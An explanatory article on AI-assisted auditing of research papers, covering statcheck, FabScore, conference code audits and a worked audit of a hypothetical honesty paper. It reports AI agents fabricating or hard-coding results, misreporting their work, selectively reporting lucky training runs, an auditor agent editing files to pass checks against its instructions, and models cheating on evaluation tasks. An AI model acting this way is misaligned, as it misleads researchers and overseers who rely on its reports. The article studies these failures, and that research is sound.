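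Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, examined a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first was about a statement that simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. The AI's proposed correction gave too much weight to a calibration that astronomers generally avoid. A few claims about familiar papers can't establish what share of the 872 is wrong, but they are enough to show that experts should have checked a random sample before anyone announced the total.

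*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a mathematician's much better experience using AI to check a few dozen papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in the proof of a theorem in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a section that had long seemed doubtful. This is encouraging, but a checker that was right about only half the papers it flagged would still get five out of five roughly one time in 32. Mathematics also suits this kind of checking, because a specialist can usually tell from the paper alone whether a proof works.

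Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) described the technology as adept at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja analizuje prace naukowe. Odkryła coś niepokojącego* gives the example of Sebastian Pios, a researcher in Hangzhou who was using AI to predict properties of molecules. Some predictions disagreed with the boiling points in a trusted 75-year-old database, which could equally have meant that the predictions or the database were wrong. Pios went back to the literature and found that the reference values were wrong, in some cases because of misprints or century-old measurements. Geekweek also reports that experts warn that such tools often raise false alarms and need constant supervision.

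### Projects that need more experts

Two projects showed early on how hard it is to find people to check the flags. The Black Spatula Project is a volunteer effort named after a study of toxic flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The study contained a simple multiplication error, which came to light after many people had thrown their utensils away. The volunteers inspired YesNoError, a company-style venture with its own cryptocurrency.

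Heise's *No more calculation errors?* reports that, as of 2025, Black Spatula had analysed about 500 papers, at a cost of 15 cents to several dollars each, and YesNoError had analysed more than 37,000 in two months. Black Spatula contacted the affected authors directly, while YesNoError listed the papers on its website, although people had not yet checked most of the flags.

Heise gives Black Spatula's false-alarm rate as about 10%. This could mean that 10% of its flags are wrong, which would make its precision 90%. It could also mean that the checker wrongly flags 10% of sound papers, which would make its specificity 90%. In the earlier example of 10,000 papers, it would then raise 980 false alarms, and its precision would be about 16% even with a recall of 90%.

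Steve Newman, who founded Black Spatula, said the project's biggest bottleneck was finding experts to verify the errors. The project recruits volunteers through a public sign-up sheet, while YesNoError planned to pay checkers in cryptocurrency. Payment might attract more people, but checkers paid per flag have a reason to work quickly, so someone would also need to check a sample of their verdicts.

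### An AI review for every AAAI submission

A conference can handle false alarms more easily because it already has experts who read the papers. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviews took less than a day to generate and cost less than $1 per paper. Each was clearly labelled, gave no score and came in addition to at least two human reviews.

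The system used GPT-5 in five stages covering the paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and could search the web for related work. GPT-5 then wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it.

A survey of authors and committee members received 5,834 responses, 2,009 of them about AI reviews. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows some of the differences between the average ratings of AI and human reviews.

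| Statement about the review | AI rating minus human rating |
|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |
| Made technical errors itself | +0.22 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | +0.38 |

Respondents thought the AI reviews found more errors than human reviews but also contained more errors of their own. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. In written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. They also mentioned nitpicking, excessive length, and misread equations and tables.

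These responses are opinions, and nobody verified the errors reported in the reviews. The 2,009 responses could cover at most 9% of the AI reviews, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to respond. Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, perhaps because the reviews seldom contained anything decisive or because busy reviewers ignored them.

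Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 planted errors. It found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for GPT-5 with a single instruction to review the paper. This test didn't measure false alarms either. Of the 154 errors about a paper's significance, the stage responsible for that topic found 82, but the final review mentioned only 69, so revising a list of criticisms can evidently remove valid criticisms along with doubtful ones.

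Some authors had no opportunity to correct a false alarm. Authors whose papers passed the first phase could reply to all their reviews in the second. Those rejected in the first phase received the AI review only with the rejection, after the committee could already have used it to decide.

### Statcheck reports on 50,000 papers

In August 2016, Chris Hartgerink, a PhD student at Tilburg University, ran statcheck on more than 50,000 psychology papers and began posting a report on each one to PubPeer, a process described in Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*. Authors received an email even if the program had found no errors. Motherboard reported that statcheck recalculated over 688,000 results, and quoted one researcher who asked whether "peer-review by algorithm" would come next.

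The Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop was irritated when an email alerted her to a discussion of one of her papers, which turned out to be a report that the program had found no errors. The program flagged two results in another paper. Bishop agreed that a missing degree of freedom needed correcting, but thought the p-values were probably right. She said she would accept the postings if the program was right 99% of the time, but not if it was right only 90% of the time, because many people would waste time checking their papers.

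Even a specificity of 99% might be too low for screening thousands of papers. In the developers' validity study, statcheck's specificity with the default setting was between 96.0% and 98.7% per result, depending on the definition of an error. A typical article in their survey had 11 results. If false alarms were independent, between 13% and 36% of articles with no errors would receive at least one. The true share is probably lower, because one unusual correction can cause all the false alarms in an article. A psychologist who commented on the Retraction Watch article had two papers flagged, and one of the reports seemed to consist entirely of false alarms about corrected p-values.

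Hartgerink replied that statcheck's results always need a manual check, and acknowledged that some disputed flags were the program's mistakes. He defended the reports of zero errors as a way to endorse sound work. That argument is weak, because a report of zero errors covers only the results that statcheck could read.

The German Psychological Society's *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016) complains that Hartgerink scanned papers without their authors' knowledge, did not verify the results and posted them without first letting the authors comment. The society wanted authors to see flags before they were posted. It also wanted false flags removed immediately, which was apparently difficult on PubPeer.

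Hartgerink and the statcheck developers defended public posting in their *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society*. They said that, in their experience, writing to authors about errors had not led to any documented corrections, and that authors were free to reply on PubPeer. Private letters may achieve nothing, but replying is a poor remedy for a false alarm, since the author has to notice the flag and do the work of answering it, and some readers will see only the accusation.

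### Whom to tell first

The author is usually the best person to check a flag, because they know whether two people skipped a question or ages were recorded in whole years. A false alarm sent privately takes some of the author's time but doesn't harm their reputation. The main weakness of private notice is that authors can ignore it. The lab behind the pizza papers released its data only after van der Zee and colleagues had published their list of inconsistencies.

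Authors have more reason to act before they publish. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Google researchers tested a checker for authors on 26 papers from the SPOT benchmark, which contained 29 real errors in equations or proofs. They report that a single request to a model would have caught more than half of the errors, and their full tool nearly all of them. The test covers only one type of error and measures recall, not the false alarm rate. But false alarms do the least damage at this stage, because an author can dismiss one without anyone else seeing it.

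Editors can require authors to respond to a flagged result before publishing a paper. PsychOpen, a psychology publisher, has run statcheck on every accepted article since the beginning of 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication. An author can explain a false alarm to the editor in a sentence or two. After publication, editors have less leverage and may be reluctant to reopen a case, and much alignment research has no editor.

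Public posting is the only one of these methods that warns people who already rely on a result. It is easiest to justify when any reader can verify the problem. It takes a minute to confirm that 28 whole-number answers cannot have a mean of 5.19, but a specialist may need hours to assess a claim that the methods contain "clear errors". A public list of unchecked flags, like YesNoError's, leaves readers and the named authors to check them.

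An auditor could sensibly handle most flags by first having a person verify them, then writing to the author and allowing a few weeks for an answer, and then contacting the editor if there is one. If the problem still matters and nobody has resolved it, the auditor can publish it together with any reply. The deadline may reasonably be much shorter if the error is in a safety report that a company is using to justify releasing a model.

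The audit can also start small. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article with experience running large automated tools suggested that Hartgerink should have checked 1,000 papers first and posted only the reports with errors. He could then have quadrupled the number each round. Rare bugs tend to appear only as a tool processes more papers, so starting small would have let authors report them while there were still only dozens of false alarms.

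## Checking reported numbers against code and logs

A check on the paper alone can't detect numbers that someone calculated correctly from invented or wrong data. Suppose someone had made up the pigs-can-fly study's 28 whole-number answers without running the experiment, then analyzed them with ordinary statistics software. The mean would pass GRIM, the standard deviation would pass GRIMMER, and the p-value would match its t-value.

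*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a conference paper, with an AI system as its main author, that reports a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%. The paper defines this as the share of attempts that reached the goal within a step limit. The evaluation script, however, starts from a fixed rate of 0.85 and simulates the results with a random number generator. The reported figure is entirely plausible. TAB-AUDIT tries to recognise invented results from how their tables look, but reading the script is more direct here.

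### What a coding agent compares

Suppose a paper reports that a monitor caught 84% of the deceptive answers in a public data set. A coding agent can read the paper's evaluation script to find out which data it loads and how it calculates the 84%. The agent can also look for the number in the logs, the files that a program writes while it runs. It can then run the script again and compare the new result with the reported 84%.

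Reading the script, checking the log and rerunning the code are all worth doing because each misses some errors. If the script contains the line "recall = 0.84", both the log and a fresh run will give 0.84, and only reading the script will reveal the problem. If the authors copied the figure for a different monitor into the paper, the script will look fine but the log will show a different number. If they changed the script after the experiment, the log may match the paper while a fresh run does not.

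### FabScore

FabScore, the program that Chen and colleagues built, does this for papers by AI systems in four stages:

1. **Extraction.** A coding agent lists the numerical results in the tables and results section, along with the figures. Each one is a claim to check. Settings, such as the number of training rounds, don't count.
2. **Reading.** The agent compares each claim with the code and stored logs without running anything. For a figure, finding the finished image is not enough, and the agent has to find the data behind it.
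3. **Running.** If reading does not settle a claim but the code looks usable, the agent runs the experiment.
4. **Verdict.** The agent gives each claim one of six verdicts.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 AI-written papers that came with code. The papers contained 6,978 claims.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the logs or a fresh run supports the claim | 50.0% |
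| No code files, or insufficient evidence (two verdicts) | The agent could not settle the claim | 28.8% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The number differs from the logs or a fresh run | 3.0% |

The three kinds of fabrication add up to 1,479 claims, or 21.2%. "Fabrication" is too harsh for some of them, because it covers any mismatch, including one caused by a programming bug or a wrongly coded formula. However, under FabScore's instructions, the agent may not call a claim fabricated only because the code is missing.

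Of the 144 papers, 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors. FabScore found at least one fabrication in 38 of the 54, including 16 of the 27 accepted papers. It couldn't settle 68.5% of the claims in the accepted papers, so those papers may have more problems. Papers from FARS, a newer research system, did much better, with fabrications in 0.4% of claims.

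### How reliable the verdicts are

Six AI researchers checked every fabrication that FabScore had flagged in 30 of the papers. Two of them examined each flag and agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of the 144 flags FabScore raised when it used Anthropic's Claude Code as its coding agent, a precision of 98.6%. When it used OpenAI's Codex, they confirmed 270 of 337, or 80.1%. In 54 of Codex's 67 false alarms, the researchers thought there was too little evidence to decide, so Codex had treated missing support as a contradiction.

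Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because of its precision. They did not measure recall, because people would have had to find every fabrication in the papers. Judging by their own figures, though, recall was probably low. If the two agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, the 30 papers contained at least the 270 real fabrications that Codex found. Claude Code found 142, at most 53% of the total. The overall rate of 21.2% is therefore probably an underestimate.

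### How few fabrications were impossible numbers

Chen and colleagues also had a Claude model assign a main reason to each fabricated claim. Among the experiment fabrications, the most common reason (44.6%) was that simulated or hard-coded values had replaced part of the experiment. Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% contradicted the stored logs. In one case, the paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the results file had 2.2.

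Only 2.9% of the result fabrications, or about six claims, had "mathematically impossible value" as their reason. That is 0.4% of all 1,479 fabricated claims. If those six were the only impossible numbers, a perfect set of arithmetic tests would have missed more than 99% of the fabrications.

The true share could well be higher, because each claim received only one main reason. An impossible number from a hard-coded script would normally count as a hard-coded value. FabScore's rule for choosing between verdicts has the same effect, since it ranks data problems above experiment problems, and experiment problems above result problems, when a claim fits several kinds of fabrication. Invented percentages can easily fail GRIM. For example, a hard-coded success rate of 85% is impossible with 30 attempts.

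FabScore doesn't run GRIM or rebuild confusion matrices, so it may also have missed impossible numbers. Running the arithmetic tests on the same 1,479 claims would show whether it did. Even if the share of fabrications with impossible numbers turned out to be 20 times higher, the tests would still miss more than 90% of all fabrications.

AI reviewers did only slightly better. The 38 Agents4Science papers with fabrications contained 1,027 fabricated claims, and the conference's AI reviewers questioned 142 of them, or 13.8%. They questioned about half of the data fabrications but only a tenth of the experiment fabrications. Of the 49 reviews that caught something, 31 noticed a contradiction within the paper and two noticed a mismatch with the code. These reviews date from 2025, and current models would probably find more contradictions, but even they would have to open the script to tell whether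 a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5% was fabricated.

### 135 papers by newer agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested newer agents on harder tasks. Scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, producing 135 papers with code and logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged each paper four times against a list of conditions that the agents had seen in advance. Alfaqeeh and colleagues later re-analysed these papers.

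No paper met the scientists' standard. The judge recorded these defects in the 114 that failed the integrity check, and many had several:

| Defect | Papers |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used test data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
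| Results for earlier methods are wrong | 15 |
| Hard-coded results appear as computed ones | 2 |

Hard-coded results were common in the FabScore study and almost absent here. The comparison is rough because the tasks and judges differ, but newer agents seem more likely to run an experiment and then describe it wrongly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe one paper that reports 400 rounds of training when the logs record 320, and another that reports ten repeated runs when the agent did nine.

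Some agents also checked their own work badly. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built a completeness check from the list of runs in that script, so the check reported 41 out of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing.

A paper passed the integrity check only if it met every condition, and 21 papers did. If meeting 90% of the conditions had been enough, only 31 would have passed.

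The choice of judge matters more, because it changes how many papers fail. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents whose papers it judged, and it came first, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. Both rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking.

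Lee and colleagues also compared their judge with the scientists, and the two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its goal. However, the scientists worked from the papers, and nobody asked them whether the numbers matched the logs, so their agreement is little evidence that the 114 integrity verdicts are right.

### Numbers from the wrong run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for the source of individual numbers in 18 of the papers and found 53 that the agents' files did not support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but described something else. One paper's reported average error was a standard deviation from another experiment. A multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

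Simply searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor check. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each matching entry in the files:

score = shared words / √(words in either × words around the claim)

The program certifies a number if its best match in the files scores at least 0.12 and no slightly altered version of the number scores as high. For example, one paper reports an entropy of 0.8749, and a results file contains the entry "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. This match scores 0.38, so the number passes. Another paper reports a result of 0.1000, which appears 24 times in the files. The best match is a configuration setting that scores 0.11, so the program does not certify the number.

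This method misses about two thirds of the numbers that have support. Among the numbers it didn't certify, people found support for 57% in one sample and 72% in another, so an uncertified number should count as unchecked. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised 95% of the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 numbers that belonged to something else. When both methods accepted a number, they were right in 51 of 52 cases.

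People also report numbers from the wrong version of an analysis. Lee and colleagues compared running time with paper quality and reported a correlation-like measure as −0.324 in a table but −0.302 in the text. They also wrote 105 submissions instead of 135 in several places in the text. Both errors are probably left over from an earlier version with fewer agents.

### Audits of conference papers

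In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a coding agent to audit a random sample of 100 NeurIPS papers. Code was available for 87, and the agent reported 609 discrepancies in them. Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. As with FabScore, precision is high but recall is unknown. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

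A more widely reported audit covered all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, less than 1% of submissions. SAI, a research-review company co-founded by University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published it in July 2026. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI's system downloads a paper's code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the results with the paper.

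*AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that 92 of the papers had at least five checkable claims. The system reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in eight. 机器之心 gives the same counts but out of 105 papers, so the share of papers above 80% is either 8.7% or 7.6%. The system reproduced between 28% and 30% of the median paper's claims, whether the count included papers with only one checkable claim or was limited to those with at least five.

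These figures are easy to exaggerate. 程 begins by reporting that 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced, but that count is 92 minus 34, so it includes papers for which the system reproduced up to 40% of the claims.

SAI also has a commercial interest in the result, because an audit in which most papers fail is good advertising for a company that reviews papers. The failures may still be real. One paper's main selling point was that only 0.77% of a model's parameters were trained, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. Another included a reliability table for an AI judge that its code did not contain. The audit needs a test like the one FabScore had, in which independent experts examine a random sample of the failures.

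Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised a larger and less controlled exercise that summer. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 accepted papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266 papers (12%) and falsified or contested at least one claim in 23% of the papers.

### Missing code and withdrawn models

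A low score in any of these audits may mean that the agent could not run the experiment. Only 104 of the 168 ICML papers had public code, and some of that code lacked files or relied on software that no longer worked. Four papers depended on models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. (Safety research has the further problem that some models and data were never public.)

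In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), Claude Code assessed a program that writes fake papers to test AI reviewers. The code looked complete and its settings matched the submitted paper, but the results were on another website and no script calculated the paper's acceptance rates. Claude Code rated the submission as high risk and recommended asking the authors for the results and the missing scripts.

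That advice was sensible, but some of the reasons for the rating were wrong. The agent claimed that "gpt-5", "o3", "o4-mini" and "gpt-4.1" were not real models and listed this as a critical problem. OpenAI had released all four by the time of the audit in October 2025, but the agent assessed them "as of January 2025", apparently relying on outdated training data. It also objected that the authors had left out their API keys, which work like passwords and should never be published.

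The agent overlooked a small piece of evidence in the paper's favour. By default, the program writes four papers for each of 25 ideas, so each strategy produces 100 papers and its acceptance rate must be a whole percentage. The two rates quoted in the audit, 67.0% and 82.0%, are both whole percentages. If someone had invented two rates with random decimals, both would end in .0 only 1% of the time. This match doesn't replace the missing results. A coding agent can make such checks more powerful by finding sample sizes in the code.

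### The cost of a fresh run

Rerunning a paper's experiments costs far more than running an automated check on the published paper. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the ICML papers at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues ran on published papers cost less than $0.50 per paper. At the median cost, $1 million would pay for about 112 full reproductions.

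A small-scale substitute for an experiment may test something different from the original claim. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered participants $20 each for computing. One entry, Ighomena's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, had a language model solve five mathematics problems to test a claim about a system that recommends AI agents. The model solved four, and the entry calls the 80% "directionally consistent" with the paper. It labels the test as toy-scale and marks claims that need training or special hardware as inconclusive. But 80% on five problems is compatible with a true rate from 28% to over 99%, and a model's success at mathematics problems is little evidence of how well a system recommends agents.

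Auditors can save money by running code only for the claims that matter most to a paper's conclusion. They can also check whether the stored logs support the other claims, as FabScore does before it runs any code. Auditors should then record which claims they checked by running code and which they only compared with the logs.

### Differences between runs

Many experiments give a slightly different answer each time, because training starts from random values or a language model words its answers differently. A checker has to decide how large a difference counts as a contradiction. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the paper averages n runs and the auditor averages m, the typical difference between the two averages is:

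typical difference = s × √(1/n + 1/m)

Suppose a paper reports an average accuracy of 84.0% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the auditor can do only one run. The new result will typically differ from the reported average by 0.8 × √1.2, or about 0.9 points. A result of 83% would not be suspicious, but 79% would suggest that something has changed.

The formula assumes that the paper reports every run. If the authors ran the experiment ten times and reported only the best result, that result would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or 1.2 points here. An auditor who reran the experiment once and got a lower score could not tell whether the cause was selection or bad luck, but logs of all ten runs would reveal the selection. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study, InnovationEval, in which AI agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted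 the best result for each data set and barely mentioned the selection.

Auditors also disagree with one another. In the Hugging Face challenge, different teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. In a post on Hugging Face, one participant counted 405 claims that were marked verified in one entry and falsified in another, even though the same AI model judged every entry. In each case, either at least one verdict is wrong or the two verdicts refer to different versions of the test. For important claims, it makes sense to have a second agent repeat the check without seeing the first one's answer.

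### Code that faithfully runs a bad experiment

A paper's conclusion can be wrong even when its numbers match the code, the logs and a fresh run. Suppose researchers count an answer as a refusal whenever it contains the words "I can't". A model that replies "I can't see a problem with that" and then gives dangerous instructions would count as refusing. If the paper describes the rule accurately, FabScore would correctly verify the refusal rate, and the program that traces numbers to results files could certify it too.

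Some studies of premature birth reported almost perfect scores, but their test sets probably contained near-copies of training cases. Rerunning their code would have reproduced those scores.

A coding agent that reads the script might notice either flaw, and Iversen and colleagues report that theirs found serious methodological problems as well as mismatches. To find such problems, the agent has to go beyond comparing numbers and judge whether the experiment measures what the paper claims. A precision of 98.6% at finding mismatches doesn't show how well it would make that judgment.

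## What an AI audit of alignment research could cover and what it would miss

Nobody appears to have published a large statistical audit of alignment papers. Navaie (2026) made a small start in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coding ten alignment papers for five good practices. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations or the remaining risks. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite any of these could be as high as 28%. Navaie did the coding alone and calls the result indicative. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

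The pilot suggests that alignment papers rarely come with an independent check. But a paper usually appears before anyone has tried to replicate it, so it can hardly cite a replication, and other researchers may have checked some of these papers later. Navaie also did not test whether the papers' numbers were right.

### An audit of 30 interpretability projects

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) did check results against code, in mechanistic interpretability. This branch of alignment research tries to explain a model's behavior by finding the computations inside the model that cause it. The team (which included Chenhao Tan, whose company audited the ICML papers) built an auditor called MechEvalAgent on Claude Code and gave it 30 projects. An AI agent produced 20 of them, and humans wrote the other ten.

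MechEvalAgent uses a pass/fail checklist that covers whether the code runs, whether a rerun gives the reported results, whether the conclusions follow, and whether the findings hold for another model. Human experts using the same checklist recorded 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of those (77%) and reported 51 that the experts had not.

In one project, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. No arithmetic test would have flagged the 0.66, because it was calculated correctly from those examples. The human expert also missed the omission.

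Some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms. MechEvalAgent examined each project three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any run. This catches more faults, but it also collects the false alarms from all three runs. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's work highly, but they assessed only one run and were also authors of the study.

In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a passing result, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated the edits, and Bai and colleagues also restricted the agent's access to the files. Any audit should keep an untouched copy of the project for comparison.

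With full access, MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of items. When it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The restricted versions did worse because they marked too many items as failed. The comparison is a little unfair, since an auditor that can't run code has no good way to judge whether the code runs, but it suggests that auditors should mark such items as unchecked.

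### One safety paper from start to finish

Suppose a company trains a model to be more honest and publishes a paper about it. The test has 200 scenarios in which the model has broken a rule while writing code and a user asks what happened. A second language model, the grader, decides whether each answer is deceptive. The paper reports that the share of deceptive answers fell from 31.5% to 6.2% ± 0.5% and concludes that the training removes the model's tendency to deceive.

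The arithmetic tests flag two problems. Twelve of 200 answers is 6.0%, and 13 is 6.5%, so 6.2% is impossible. The margin of 0.5 points is also too small to be a standard error, which would be about 1.7 points.

Both have explanations in the logs. Six scenarios crashed, which left 194, and 12 out of 194 is 6.2%, so the reported percentage is right and the reported number of scenarios is wrong. The 0.5 is the standard deviation over three repeats of the test on the same trained model.

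The logs also show that the company trained the model five times from different random starting points. The shares of deceptive answers were 6.2%, 11%, 13%, 16% and 19%, and the paper reports only the lowest. The average is 13%, and the standard deviation between training runs is about 5 points, ten times the margin printed in the paper.

Next comes the grader. Suppose people label a sample of answers from before the training, and find that the grader catches 70% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The auditor can then correct the reported rate:

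true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Before the training, the true rate was (31.5 − 2) / (70 − 2), or about 43%. The same calculation for the trained model gives 6.2%, which matches the measured rate because the grader's two kinds of error cancel out. But the training may have taught the model to deceive in subtler ways. If the grader catches only 20% of the trained model's deceptions, the true rate is (6.2 − 2) / (20 − 2), or about 23%, and the training has only roughly halved the rate. People would have to label the trained model's answers as well to find out, and they could read all 194.

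Finally, the auditor has to check whether the conclusion follows from the results. Every scenario is about rule-breaking in code, so the test provides little evidence about whether the model would deceive someone about their medical results. The table lists the main faults an audit would look for in a paper like this.

| Fault | Check that could catch it | Material the check needs |
|---|---|---|
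| Wrong percentage | GRIM | The number of cases and how the researchers scored them |
| Wrong error bar | Recompute the standard error | The rate, the number of cases and the number of runs |
| Hard-coded result | Read the script that produces the number | The code |
| Selective reporting | Compare the paper with every run | Complete logs, including abandoned runs |
| Unreliable AI grader | Compare its verdicts with human labels, separately for each model | The models' answers and the grader's verdicts |
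| Test that does not measure what it claims | Expert judgment, and other tests of the same property | The prompts, sample answers and preferably the model |
| Conclusion stronger than the results | Compare each claim with its evidence | The paper, plus logs if it omits failed attempts |

### Correct numbers from the wrong test

Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research has to measure proxies instead, such as answers to honesty tests, and then judge how much these reveal. They argue that people's judgment on such questions is systematically flawed. If so, an AI auditor that learned from human approval would probably repeat people's mistakes.

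An auditor can still find specific defects in a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. A coding agent could search for clues like this. Other clues could cause the same problem, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use.

An auditor can also compare a test with other tests of the same property. If two honesty tests rank ten models in nearly opposite orders, at least one of them is probably not measuring honesty in general. Agreement is weaker evidence that both tests are valid, since they could have the same flaw.

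Safety claims are also harder to support than most. Navaie notes that alignment research has to show what a model won't do, even under pressure, whereas capability research shows what it can do. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the result applies only to situations like those tested. An auditor can do this calculation from the paper alone and catch a claim of near-perfect safety based on 200 scenarios, but can't use it to tell whether the tests resemble real use.

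Scoring rules can matter more than random noise. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated on some tasks, and the estimate depends on how METR counts them:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
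| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

All three estimates can follow correctly from the same data. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. An auditor with the transcripts could check which attempts were cheating, but couldn't determine by arithmetic which rule for handling them is best.

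Time horizons measure capability, but safety tests involve similar choices. In the honesty paper, counting all six crashed scenarios as deception would make the deception rate 18 out of 200, or 9%. METR reported all three of its estimates, and safety papers could do the same when a result depends on a debatable rule.

### Lucky runs and generous write-ups

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) gives a clear example of research reports that mislead without stating much that is false. It summarises early results from InnovationEval, a test run by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a better way to train a model. Epoch AI compared their results with the gain from a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen.

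Assessed generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part of the method that stayed within the task achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the result, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats briefly and for only some measures, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on.

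This evidence comes from two agents on one task, and Owen and Bye are unsure how far the behaviour was intentional. It still matters for an audit because the inflated scores came from real training runs, so a checker that compared the paper with the highest-scoring run would find that they matched. The repeats showed up in the transcripts. Human researchers seldom write down why they repeated an experiment, so AI-written research may be easier to audit for selective reporting, provided the authors release the agent's full record.

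An auditor can catch some overstated conclusions by comparing them with the paper's own results. In the study by Bai and colleagues, an agent claimed to have found the part of a model that handles unanswerable questions, but switching that part off had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random parts. MechEvalAgent detected the contradiction, while the human judges wrote only that the justification was insufficient. An auditor will find it harder to tell that a method is old or useless if the paper doesn't say so, because that requires knowing the earlier work or testing the method without its supposed improvement.

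Flagging an overstatement may not lead to better research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that two agents responded to criticism by adding caveats to their findings and kept pursuing unpromising directions. They also ignored rules about how often to request AI reviews of their work. An agent should therefore not control the audit of its own work.

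### When the code, data or model is private

If a company keeps its code private, an auditor can try to rebuild the experiment from the paper, but current evidence suggests that agents seldom succeed. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested four agents on 100 machine-learning papers. The table shows how often three of the agents reproduced the papers' claims.

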